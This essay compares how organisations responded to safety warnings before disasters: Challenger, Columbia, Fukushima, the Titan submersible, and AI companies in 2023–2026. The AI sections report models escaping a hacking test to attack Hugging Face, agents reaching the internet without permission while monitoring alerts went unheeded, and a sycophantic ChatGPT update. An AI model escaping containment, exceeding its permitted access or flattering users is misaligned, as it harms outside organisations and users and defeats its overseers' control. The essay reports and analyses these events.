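Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold had stiffened the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through the joint. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had feared this the night before. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* contains detailed testimony about that evening.

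Thiokol's staff in Utah held a conference call with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended not launching unless the seals were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, explained that on the 53°F flight hot gas had leaked past the first of two seals and blackened the grease behind it. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the colder flight was much worse, but he could not quantify the risk.

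George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation against launching. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, objected that a rule against launching below 53°F might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about 30 minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. The most senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers present reversed the recommendation and supported launching.

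Lund later explained the change by saying, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Demanding proof of danger means delaying a launch only when danger is almost certain. Yet earlier that evening Thiokol had suggested that NASA wait only until noon or the afternoon. With seven lives and a shuttle at risk, so short a wait would have been worthwhile even if the chance of disaster was small.

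Thiokol's engineers also had stronger evidence than they presented. The Rogers Commission later used data the engineers already had to compare all the earlier flights, including those without damage. Heat had damaged the seals on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice "to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems among themselves. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, testified that he had decided not to tell the shuttle programme's leaders about the dispute. Mulloy spoke to the programme's manager by phone that night about rough seas where the boosters would land, but did not mention the seals. That manager, the launch director and the head of NASA's spaceflight division testified that they had not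 known of Thiokol's objections.

Overconfidence at the top therefore can't explain why NASA ignored the warning. NASA's power as Thiokol's customer mattered instead, because it affected the people giving the advice. Hardy had said he would not launch against Thiokol's recommendation, so the company could probably have stopped the launch by keeping to its original advice. Those involved disagreed about how much pressure they had felt. Mason said NASA's remarks made little difference to him, and he and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts.

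### How damage became normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had together gradually come to accept signs of danger, a process she called the normalization of deviance. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

Under the original design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the seals at all. When seals came back damaged from a flight, engineers studied the damage, decided the remaining margin was sufficient and formally accepted the risk. They then judged the next flight by the damage they had already accepted, so slightly worse damage seemed tolerable too. The standard could slip in this way without anyone breaking a rule or ignoring a colleague.

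Much of the testimony to the commission fits this account. For six flights in a row, Mulloy had waived a restriction on launching with the seal problem. Marshall no longer classed seal damage as an anomaly, so it did not trigger reports to senior managers. Even Boisjoly's main chart that night listed the reasons for continuing to fly, which he said had reassured him as long as conditions stayed within past experience. Thiokol's objection to launching in the cold seemed to Marshall's managers to contradict what the company had told them before.

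*Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, notes that the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. The commission held that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell their superiors. Vaughan better explains why the shuttle was still flying with a known fault in January 1986. Her theory is less convincing about the evening before the launch, when the engineers who spoke opposed launching and only managers favoured it. Deference to NASA better explains that split.

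### Columbia

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*. They could not tell how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so several asked for pictures from spy satellites or military telescopes, but NASA never obtained any. On 1 February 2003, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

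Thiokol's engineers had recommended against a launch, whereas Columbia's engineers were asking for the data they needed to decide whether to give a warning. The mission management team, led by Linda Ham, instead accepted a hurried analysis. Spaceflight Now reported that the analysis predicted, at worst, localised damage to the heat-resistant tiles that might need repair between flights. It relied on a model tested on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam that hit the wing.

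Accounts of Ham's role conflict. CBS News cited a report that she did not know about three requests for images. She said nobody had told her who wanted them. Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer who wanted the images, attended a key meeting but apparently did not say so there, and later regretted his silence. According to the Space.com article *NASA's Procedures, Culture Under Fire*, Ham turned the images down because she thought NASA did not need them. Both accounts could be true if she cancelled a request without learning which engineers had made it or why.

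The history of the foam closely resembles that of the seals. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* explains that engineers at first considered foam loss dangerous, but managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem after foam fell off on many flights without causing a disaster. The board also found that the engineers were expected to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had been in 1986. Managers were under pressure to complete the core of the International Space Station by February 2004, and declaring foam a danger to the crew would have threatened that date.

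Vaughan's theory fits this case better than an explanation based on senior people's arrogance, because the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the attitudes of both managers and engineers "clearly overconfident". Rank still mattered, because an engineer with doubts found it hard to press them in a meeting of managers. NASA's later reforms tried to make that easier.

Ham may also have seen little point in the pictures. According to the Space.com article, she might have been right that nobody could have repaired serious damage in orbit. But the board judged that launching another shuttle to rescue the crew would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough. People have less reason to investigate a danger if they assume they can do nothing about it.

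### Fukushima

In 2008, staff at TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's design allowed for 5.7 metres. The staff assumed that a large earthquake could strike anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's east coast, as a government panel had concluded in 2002.

Staff reported the result in June 2008 to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. Muto approved a plan to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review its method for estimating tsunamis, but did not order new defences. The head of the division learned of the result by June 2010, but the company's board did not discuss it. Meanwhile, Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government institute, told a regulatory panel in 2009 that leaving out the evidence of a huge ninth-century tsunami was unacceptable. TEPCO showed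 its estimates to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the plant and disabled its cooling, and three reactors melted down.

Seeking a second opinion was not unreasonable in itself, since the panel's conclusion was disputed and a timeline from TEPCO (2011) lists a survey that found no sediment from the ninth-century tsunami in the south of the prefecture. The question is whether the risk was small enough to leave the plant unprotected during the review.

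The government panel had put the chance of such an earthquake on any one stretch of the trench at about 6% in 30 years, or roughly 0.6% in three. The Japanese government later estimated the cost of the accident at ¥21.5 trillion. Even if TEPCO had halved the panel's estimate, a three-year wait carried an expected loss of about ¥65bn. That would have justified at least cheap measures, such as watertight doors and back-up generators on higher ground, though a sea wall might not have been ready by 2011. This calculation is harsh on TEPCO, because nobody had the ¥21.5 trillion figure in 2008 and not every such earthquake would have flooded the plant.

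Japanese courts have disagreed about how strong the warning was. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion for failing to act. In 2025, a higher court overturned that ruling, and the Supreme Court upheld the criminal acquittals of Muto and another executive.

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear disaster man-made and blamed the close relationship between TEPCO, the government and the regulators. It said TEPCO's risk management was distorted, partly because the company worried more about lawsuits and reactor shutdowns than about public safety. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) identified the lack of a strong safety culture as an important contributing factor.

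Commercial incentives and a disputed warning explain most of this case. Muto knew about the estimate and had the power to order protection, but there is no clear sign that power made him dismissive of experts. Postponing the decision spared TEPCO an immediate expense and the embarrassment of admitting that its plant was unsafe. Vaughan's theory fits only loosely, because TEPCO did not watch the damage grow from one year to the next. The company's power mattered more in its relationship with the regulator, which deferred to it and so was unlikely to insist on faster action.

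### The Titan submersible

The Titan submersible imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. One was Stockton Rush, a co-founder of OceanGate, the company that operated the Titan. He was also its chief executive, chief pilot and primary investor, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025). OceanGate had a board of directors, but witnesses said that Rush mostly used its meetings to tell members what he had decided.

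The best-documented warning came in January 2018 from OceanGate's director of marine operations, whom Fortune (2024) identifies as David Lochridge. After inspecting the first version of the Titan, Lochridge listed 26 components that needed attention and said nobody should dive in it until OceanGate had dealt with them. The next day, in a two-hour meeting that Rush recorded, Lochridge argued for more testing of the carbon-fibre hull. Rush said the company had hired him for his attention to safety, but his view was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later.

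Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency, and OceanGate sued him. The agency had a backlog and never began its investigation. Lochridge withdrew the complaint that December because of the emotional strain and the lack of progress.

His report concerned OceanGate's first hull, which the company retired after a pilot found a crack in it in 2019. Rush and the passengers died in its replacement. OceanGate took the same approach to testing the new hull, and carried passengers in it to the Titanic, 3,840 metres down, after only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres. In July 2022, people on board heard a loud bang as the Titan came up from a dive. The monitoring data from that season pointed to serious damage, but OceanGate did not act on it. When a contractor raised concerns about this and other problems, a company director told her that she didn't have "an explorer mindset",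 and OceanGate sent her home early.

The Coast Guard found that the main causes included inadequate design and testing, and a workplace where the threat of being fired discouraged people from raising concerns. The US National Transportation Safety Board's separate inquiry, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), also faulted the company's engineering process.

Of the four cases, this one best fits an explanation based on power. Rush heard specific warnings, so his response can't be explained by people staying silent. His colleagues had not gradually come to accept the risk with him either. Lochridge objected before the first deep dive, and more than 20 outside specialists signed a letter urging OceanGate to follow the industry's safety practices.

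OceanGate was also so short of money by 2023 that it asked employees to go without pay for a time. It had left the Titan outdoors through part of a Canadian winter after being quoted $1,750 for a cover. Fortune reported Lochridge's testimony that the whole idea of the company was to make money. But Rush was the first person to test the design and repeatedly dived in it himself. Like the chief executives who held their stock options for too long, he risked more on his own judgement than someone who secretly believed the warnings would have. The Coast Guard concluded that Rush ignored the 2022 warning signs because of financial pressure, operational demands and overconfidence.

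The Coast Guard also described a case in which an employee had the power to refuse. In the spring of 2019, OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve the first hull for that summer's Titanic expedition, because it was flexing too much and its alarms suggested structural problems. Rush scheduled more tests instead of overruling him. The crack appeared soon afterwards, the expedition did not go ahead, and Rush fired the director. A later director of engineering left in early 2023, partly over safety, and Rush did not fill the post before that year's dives. The Coast Guard concluded that leaving the post empty removed someone who could have blocked those dives.

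Rush therefore responded differently to an employee who could only advise than to one whose approval he needed. The comparison is imperfect because the evidence against the hull was stronger in 2019 than in 2018, and much of this account comes from the director himself. Still, it suggests that a founder's control over who can block a decision matters at least as much as the founder's willingness to listen.

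None of this shows that power changed Rush. He may have been just as dismissive of conventional safety rules before he founded OceanGate, and that may be why he founded it.

### The cases that inquiries miss

Like the histories of surprise attacks, these inquiries leave out the warnings that people heeded and most of those that people ignored without harm. The four disasters therefore cannot show whether powerful people ignore warnings more often than others do.

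To measure the effect of power, researchers would need to count every serious warning, as in this table. The figures are invented.

| Decision-maker | Warning heeded | Warning ignored | Share heeded | Disasters after ignored warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful | 105 | 45 | 70% | 9 |
| Less powerful | 25 | 25 | 50% | 5 |

In this example, powerful people heed warnings more often, but they also receive three times as many because they make most of the big decisions. If one in five ignored warnings leads to disaster, nine of the 14 disasters happen under powerful decision-makers. Someone who read only the 14 inquiries would probably conclude, wrongly, that power makes people ignore warnings.

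Even a full count would not settle the question if the two groups received different kinds of warning. Subordinates may deal with the clear cases and send only the difficult ones upwards. Powerful people would then heed a smaller share of warnings even if they judged each one perfectly. Researchers would also need to know how strong each warning was and what people would have had to give up to act on it.

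### Judging a warning after the disaster

Knowing that a disaster happened also makes the warning seem stronger than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about a little-known war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%. Others were told that Britain had won and asked how likely they would have thought this beforehand, and their average answer was 57%. People told that a different outcome had occurred gave higher estimates for that outcome instead, so the history they had read could not explain the increase.

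It is well established that the warning did not reach the officials who decided to launch Challenger, but much less certain that they would have acted on it. The launch director said NASA would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation, and the Rogers Commission thought a launch highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. But the officials testified after seven people had died, when saying anything else would have been very difficult.

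Inquiries also focus on the one warning that came true among many that did not. Mulloy told the commission that his level of management dealt with many problems that never reached senior officials. To judge whether he should have passed this warning on, we would need to know how many other problems had looked just as serious that evening.

### A warning that a powerful person heeded

A warning can stay hidden for years even when someone acts on it. In 1978, the structural engineer William LeMessurier discovered a weakness in the Citicorp Center, a new 59-storey tower in New York that he had helped to design. The tower stands on columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. He learned that builders had bolted joints he had meant them to weld, and calculated that diagonal winds could overload those joints. He estimated that if a power cut disabled the device that steadied the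 tower, a storm strong enough to topple it would hit New York about once every 16 years.

LeMessurier took this to Citicorp's senior executives, including its chairman, Walter Wriston, who agreed to repairs. Welders worked at night for several weeks to strengthen the joints. The public did not learn the full story until 1995, when Joe Morgenstern told it in the *New Yorker* article *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*.

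Wriston's power helped because he could authorise expensive work at once. But the warning was unusually easy to heed. It included a probability and a remedy, and the engineer who gave it risked his career by admitting the fault. Citicorp owned the building, so it would have borne much of the loss. Wriston's response therefore shows that a powerful executive can act quickly when the evidence and incentives both favour action, but it is weak evidence of what he would have done if they had conflicted.

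A warning that someone heeds may still turn out to be wrong. Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later modelled the tower and questioned whether diagonal winds had been as dangerous as LeMessurier thought. The repairs were still sensible given what he and Wriston knew in 1978.

### Picking out good warnings in advance

Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R.P. Eddy tried not to rely on hindsight in *Warnings* (2017). They first studied experts whose accurate warnings had gone unheeded, including Okamura before Fukushima. From these cases they drew up a list of features to look for in the warning, the decision-makers, the person giving the warning and the critics. For example, a warning deserves more attention if it comes from a proven expert who relies on data, and if critics reject it mainly because nothing similar has happened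 before. Clarke and Eddy then applied the list to people warning about future dangers, including pandemics and advanced AI.

The list is useful for deciding which warnings to examine more closely, but it can't show how likely a warning is to be right. Clarke and Eddy derived it from people who had been right. Experts who rely on data and worry a lot are sometimes wrong, and nobody can calculate the list's false-alarm rate without studying them too. The second half of the book is a better test because it names warnings before anyone knows the outcome. The Covid-19 pandemic began within three years of publication, which gives the list some support, though many public health experts who had never used it had also predicted a pandemic.

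## AI companies that went ahead despite warnings

Outsiders can rarely search an AI company's records the way accident investigators do. Most public information about warnings inside these companies comes from leaked messages, court filings, anonymous employees and the companies' own reports.

The most useful detail in each case is why the company went ahead. Leaders fit the idea that power makes people overconfident only if they were confident that the warning was wrong. Leaders who accepted that the warning might be right but chose speed anyway were responding to incentives, or were less concerned about the possible harm than the safety team was.

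### OpenAI's tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with other organisations. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report that Business Standard ran in India, describes emails that two employees had sent to senior executives months earlier. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests meant to gauge their abilities and keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

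The warning reached senior people, who answered it and changed nothing, but it is less clear who they were. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions. Altman was not deeply involved, according to a Chinese summary of the report, 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). This does not establish that Brockman or Stuckey answered the emails, but an explanation based on Altman's personality would leave out the people who made many of the decisions.

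The link between the emails and the attack is also weaker than it first appears. OpenAI (2026) said that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company had never intended to release. The prototype was mainly responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A release date can explain why executives hurried the tests of GPT-5.6, but it gave them no reason to hurry tests of the prototype.

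More monitoring might not have prevented the attack either, because OpenAI's existing monitoring produced two signals that nobody acted on. In an August technical report, the company said that an internal team had seen AI agents getting onto the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff investigated the alert and decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

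The on-call staff presumably had far less power than the executives, yet they also let a risky test continue, so power is not necessary to explain this kind of mistake. Executives may still have influenced the decision, since people who know that their bosses want tests finished quickly will hesitate to stop one. OpenAI also wrote the report, and an account in which junior staff made the crucial decision is convenient for senior management. The company asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, for an outside assessment, but it described the subject as the models' behaviour, which is separate from how managers had handled warnings.

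### Overconfidence or haste?

The executives' reply alone doesn't show how likely they thought an escape was. They mentioned the schedule, which suggests that they chose speed, but people who think a danger is remote also talk about the schedule, because delay is the only real drawback they see.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's executives underrated the danger. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full hacking ability, and relied on what it called a "highly isolated environment" to contain them. The best evidence of overconfidence in this case is that Brockman has since admitted misjudging those abilities, as reported in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. The two employees had warned about the monitoring of tests meant to find out how capable the models were, so executives had a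 specific reason to be less sure of their estimates.

After the attack, OpenAI introduced strict controls on its systems "at the cost of research velocity", although its rivals had not slowed down. This suggests that the attack changed executives' beliefs about the danger. If they had already fully understood it and simply preferred speed, the attack would have given them less reason to change course.

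But the attack also changed their incentives. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Further lapses would now do the company much more harm, so even an executive who had believed the warning all along would have had a new reason to slow down.

OpenAI's public replies do not explain why the two employees' emails led to no change. At a press event two days after the company disclosed its role, Brockman avoided journalists' questions, saying that the investigation was still under way, according to Fortune (2026). In September, spokesperson Drew Pusateri told The New York Times that OpenAI took every safety concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said that the company had slowed some of its development and needed to improve its safety work faster, which amounts to a partial admission.

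### Other security warnings at OpenAI

Two employees told the newspaper that colleagues had spent months raising concerns about testing, and that OpenAI had ignored them or acted very slowly. People outside the company, who had no job or promotion there to protect, had similar experiences.

In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems that an attacker could have used to read employees' Slack messages. 杨 recounts that OpenAI at first objected to how the researchers had tested the flaw, and that Stuckey complained about how far they had gone to demonstrate it. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

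In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose users' private chats on a computer that an attacker had already broken into. The report went unanswered until one of the foundation's researchers privately contacted Stuckey and other people he knew at OpenAI. It then reached the right engineers, who fixed the flaw.

These two cases went wrong for different reasons. Hacktron's warning reached a senior person, who seems to have reacted defensively before accepting it. Objective-See's warning stalled on the way, and the powerful person helped to move it forward. OpenAI eventually responded in both cases, perhaps because a researcher can demonstrate a software flaw, whereas nobody can demonstrate in advance that a poorly monitored test will end in an attack.

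A longer-running dispute concerned outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, including with top leaders and the board. They described a shared code repository that let anyone with access see the technical details of many projects (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, 2026). Some staff concluded from their conversations with management that it cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

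According to the sources, the board itself heard the concerns, so blocked warnings cannot explain this case. Commercial incentives are a better explanation. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. Stricter access rules slow researchers down, and any one company that adopts them gives its rivals an advantage.

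OpenAI disputes part of the warning. It says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately under tight controls, and that the shared code does not include model weights. If so, staff may have overstated the danger. But the danger has probably grown, because AI agents can now quickly search code whose size and confusing structure might once have deterred a thief. Executives who reasonably tolerated the arrangement in 2022 would have needed to reconsider it by 2026.

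In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and prosecutors charged one of its engineers with planting it. Former employees told Reuters that they were not surprised. The device does not show that their warnings about code were right, since someone could hide a microphone even in a company with excellent access controls. According to a prosecution document, the engineer used an internal AI tool to find out which executives would be meeting Saudi ministers. This allegation is more relevant to the warnings, because broad access to internal information may have helped the engineer.

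In August, an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters's sources. The reassignment came after years of warnings but only weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so the attack probably influenced it more than the warnings did.

### When the numbers looked good

OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT is the clearest case of leaders deciding that a warning was wrong. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy, and it encouraged some people's anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

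In a post-mortem published on 2 May, OpenAI said that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, as did a trial with a small share of users, and OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over such concerns even when the figures were good.

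The warning was weak. The testers complained mostly about the model's tone and style, and OpenAI says nobody explicitly raised sycophancy in that round. By a strict definition, a feeling that something is off hardly counts as a warning, because it isn't about a specific harm. A careful decision-maker with no stake in the launch might also have overruled it.

But the decision-makers also misread the favorable evidence. The user trial measured whether people liked the new version, and people tend to like flattery. Suppose the chance of a serious sycophancy problem was initially 5%, and the testers' unease was four times as likely if the problem existed as if it didn't. Their unease would raise the chance to about 17%. If a flattering model would do well in a user trial 80% of the time and a sound model 60% of the time, good results should then have raised the chance slightly further, to about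 22%. Someone who wrongly took the good results as halving the odds of a problem would have put the chance at under 10%.

People don't need power or arrogance to make the mistake of giving too much weight to a precise number that measures the wrong thing. The post-mortem describes a collective decision and doesn't name anyone who insisted on it. It is harder to say whether commercial incentives contributed. The company benefits when people enjoy using ChatGPT, so it had good reason to want what the trial measured.

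### Earlier races to launch

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first major chance to apply its new framework for catastrophic risks. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet a deadline set by OpenAI's leaders, despite complaints from staff. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

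The staff who complained objected to the process, and many of them expected the model to pass. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that a week was enough, although the timing had been "squeezed". In April, he had warned leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that time would be tight. They agreed with him that OpenAI would release an earlier version, which the team had already checked, if the tests found anything alarming.

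That agreement counts as uptake because a warning led to an extra safeguard. The safeguard was fairly good, since a bad result could change the decision without cancelling the launch, but it could not help with a danger that a hurried test missed.

How much rushed testing matters depends on the size of the danger. Suppose there was a 2% chance that the model had a fault that would cause a $2bn accident, and that a full test would find the fault 90% of the time but a rushed test only 60%. Rushing would raise the chance of missing the fault from 0.2% to 0.8%, at an expected cost of $12m. Leaders could reasonably accept that to keep a valuable launch on schedule. If the accident would cost $200bn, the expected cost of rushing would be $1.2bn, and a few more weeks of testing would be easily worth it. OpenAI's framework was meant for accidents on the larger scale. The company said it had not cut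 corners, but its representative summed up the team's view afterwards as "Let's not do it again."

Google's launch of its Bard chatbot in March 2023 shows that a company without a founder in charge can also go ahead despite warnings. Google was under pressure to respond to ChatGPT, which had become popular a few months earlier. In April, The New York Times reported that two employees who reviewed AI products for risks had recommended against releasing Bard because it produced false and dangerous statements. According to people who spoke to the newspaper, the head of their group then edited the assessment to make the risks seem less serious. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks, and that it was not the reviewers' job to recommend for or against a launch.

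Critics said a manager weakened the warning before it reached the senior leaders who approved Bard's launch, which would mean those leaders never got to weigh the original. But if the manager was right, they received a better assessment than the reviewers had written. Either way, a group of senior people made the final decision, and Google called Bard an experiment and limited its early release. Competition with OpenAI explains the haste at least as well as any individual's confidence does.

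### Disagreements about what is acceptable

In some disputes, the two sides may have agreed about what the product would do but disagreed about whether that was acceptable. Meta's AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, are the most important example because of who made the decision. In January 2026, a court filing in the New Mexico attorney general's child-safety lawsuit against Meta made some of the company's internal messages public.

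Reuters reported that Meta's safety staff had warned that its AI companions could hold romantic and sexual conversations, including with minors. One employee wrote in a message that colleagues had pushed for controls to let parents switch the chatbots off, but that managers had refused because Zuckerberg had decided against it. According to notes from an early 2024 meeting, he wanted a less restrictive policy than staff had proposed, and favoured presenting it as a matter of choice and of avoiding censorship.

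Meta replied that the state had chosen documents selectively, and that the same documents showed Zuckerberg directing that sexually explicit companions not be available to younger users. If so, he accepted part of the warning and rejected the rest. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version.

Of all the AI cases, this is the closest to the Titan submersible in how much power one person held. Staff apparently treated Zuckerberg's decision as final. But Rush thought his engineers were wrong about the hull, whereas the reported messages don't show Zuckerberg denying that the chatbots could behave as the safety staff described. He seems to have put more weight on users' freedom and less on the possible harm. The messages are other people's accounts of his views, though, and a manager who wants to end an argument may exaggerate how firmly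 the boss has decided.

The dispute over sexual content in ChatGPT was similar. Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would allow erotica for age-verified adults, on the principle of treating adults like adults. Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive whom OpenAI later dismissed, opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI's outside mental health advisers had also opposed it, because users might become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and children might get around the age checks.

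How likely children are to get past an age check is a factual question that OpenAI could test. Whether adults should be free to risk becoming dependent on a chatbot is mainly a moral question, and mental health experts have no special authority on it. An executive could accept everything the experts said about the likely effects and still disagree with them about how much freedom adults should have. OpenAI also missed its original launch date of December 2025, so this case is clearer evidence of a disagreement than of a company going ahead.

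xAI's image tools caused obvious harm, but they are weak evidence about warnings. CNN reported that the company allowed its Grok chatbot to generate nonconsensual pornographic images of women and children for weeks before stepping in. Public complaints during those weeks were themselves a kind of warning, and the company was slow to act on them. CNN's report does not describe anyone inside xAI warning about the tools before their release or a leader rejecting such a warning. Without that, poor preparation and overconfidence look the same.

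### Comparing the decisions

In the six cases with both a reported warning and a decision to go ahead, different kinds of people made the decision.

| Case | Who decided | Reported reason for going ahead | Did leaders think the warning was wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Senior executives | Release schedule | Unclear, but they probably underrated the danger |
| Access to OpenAI's code | Top leaders, with the board aware | Keeping up with rivals, according to some staff | Partly |
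| ChatGPT update, 2025 | A group at OpenAI | Good results from tests and users | Yes |
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Leaders including the chief technology officer | Launch date | They expected the model to pass, as many staff did |
| Google's Bard, 2023 | A group of senior leaders | A limited experiment would be acceptable | Unclear, because a manager had edited the warning |
| Meta's companions, 2024 | The founder, according to staff | Users' choice | Apparently not |

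The cases don't fit the idea that power works mainly by making leaders overconfident. If it did, we would expect the most powerful person to have dismissed the warning most confidently. Zuckerberg had the most power, but his reported reasons were about values. The clearest rejection came from an unnamed group, which relied on data and faced the vaguest of the six warnings.

Zuckerberg's power also ended the argument over the policy on companions, because staff who disagreed had nobody above him to appeal to and other shareholders could not outvote him. A less powerful chief executive with the same opinions might have had to compromise. That would be an effect of structural power on uptake, even without overconfidence or advice discounting.

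Commercial pressure appears in most of the cases, whoever was in charge. Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI in 2023, and by 2026 staff at OpenAI believed that their leaders were worried about Google and Anthropic. But pressure is also the easiest explanation for employees and journalists to observe, because launch dates appear in emails and an executive's private estimate of the danger usually does not.

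### What leaks leave out

Six cases are far too few to measure how often companies ignore warnings. Leaks, like accident inquiries, also miss most of the warnings that people heeded, and people leak more readily after something goes wrong. The New York Times published its story about the two employees' emails two months after the Hugging Face attack, and it might never have heard of the emails without the attack.

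OpenAI accounts for four of the six cases, but this does not show that its leaders listen less than those at other companies. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models also attacked outside systems during tests, and their staff may have given similar warnings that never became public. OpenAI also supplied some of the evidence against itself, and a company that investigates its mistakes and publishes the results can look worse than one that stays silent. Without OpenAI's post-mortem on the ChatGPT update, outsiders would have known that the model flattered people but might not have learned that testers had felt uneasy beforehand.

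Even in these cases, the text of the warnings is mostly unavailable. The New York Times saw the two employees' emails, but OpenAI has not published them, so outsiders can't judge how specific they were or whether they proposed an affordable remedy. Without the full exchange, outsiders also can't tell whether the executives argued that an escape was unlikely or did not discuss the danger. The state investigations of OpenAI could eventually bring those documents into court, as New Mexico's lawsuit did with Meta's.

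## AI companies that delayed or stopped

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training on safety grounds. These decisions are the best evidence that leaders of AI companies respond to danger, but they count as uptake only where a warning changed what the leaders decided. Leaders can also slow down when nobody has objected, which shows that they are cautious but not that they listen to warnings.

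### OpenAI's pause in August

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI explained these steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and restarted the large run ten days later.

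In early August, OpenAI tested Astra, a model it had not yet released, and concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's framework required it to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

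OpenAI had published the first version of that framework in December 2023, long before any model came near the threshold. It also put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue. NASA's managers expected engineers to prove that Challenger was unsafe, whereas OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it could not show that the model was below the threshold.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and announced that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of attempts, and Astra never did. The delay therefore led to better safeguards, which counts as uptake even though the release followed within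 weeks.

Staff influence on the pause is harder to judge. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. The two employees whose emails executives had answered months earlier had raised much the same concern. OpenAI extended the monitoring only after the attack, in response to that public failure rather than to their warning.

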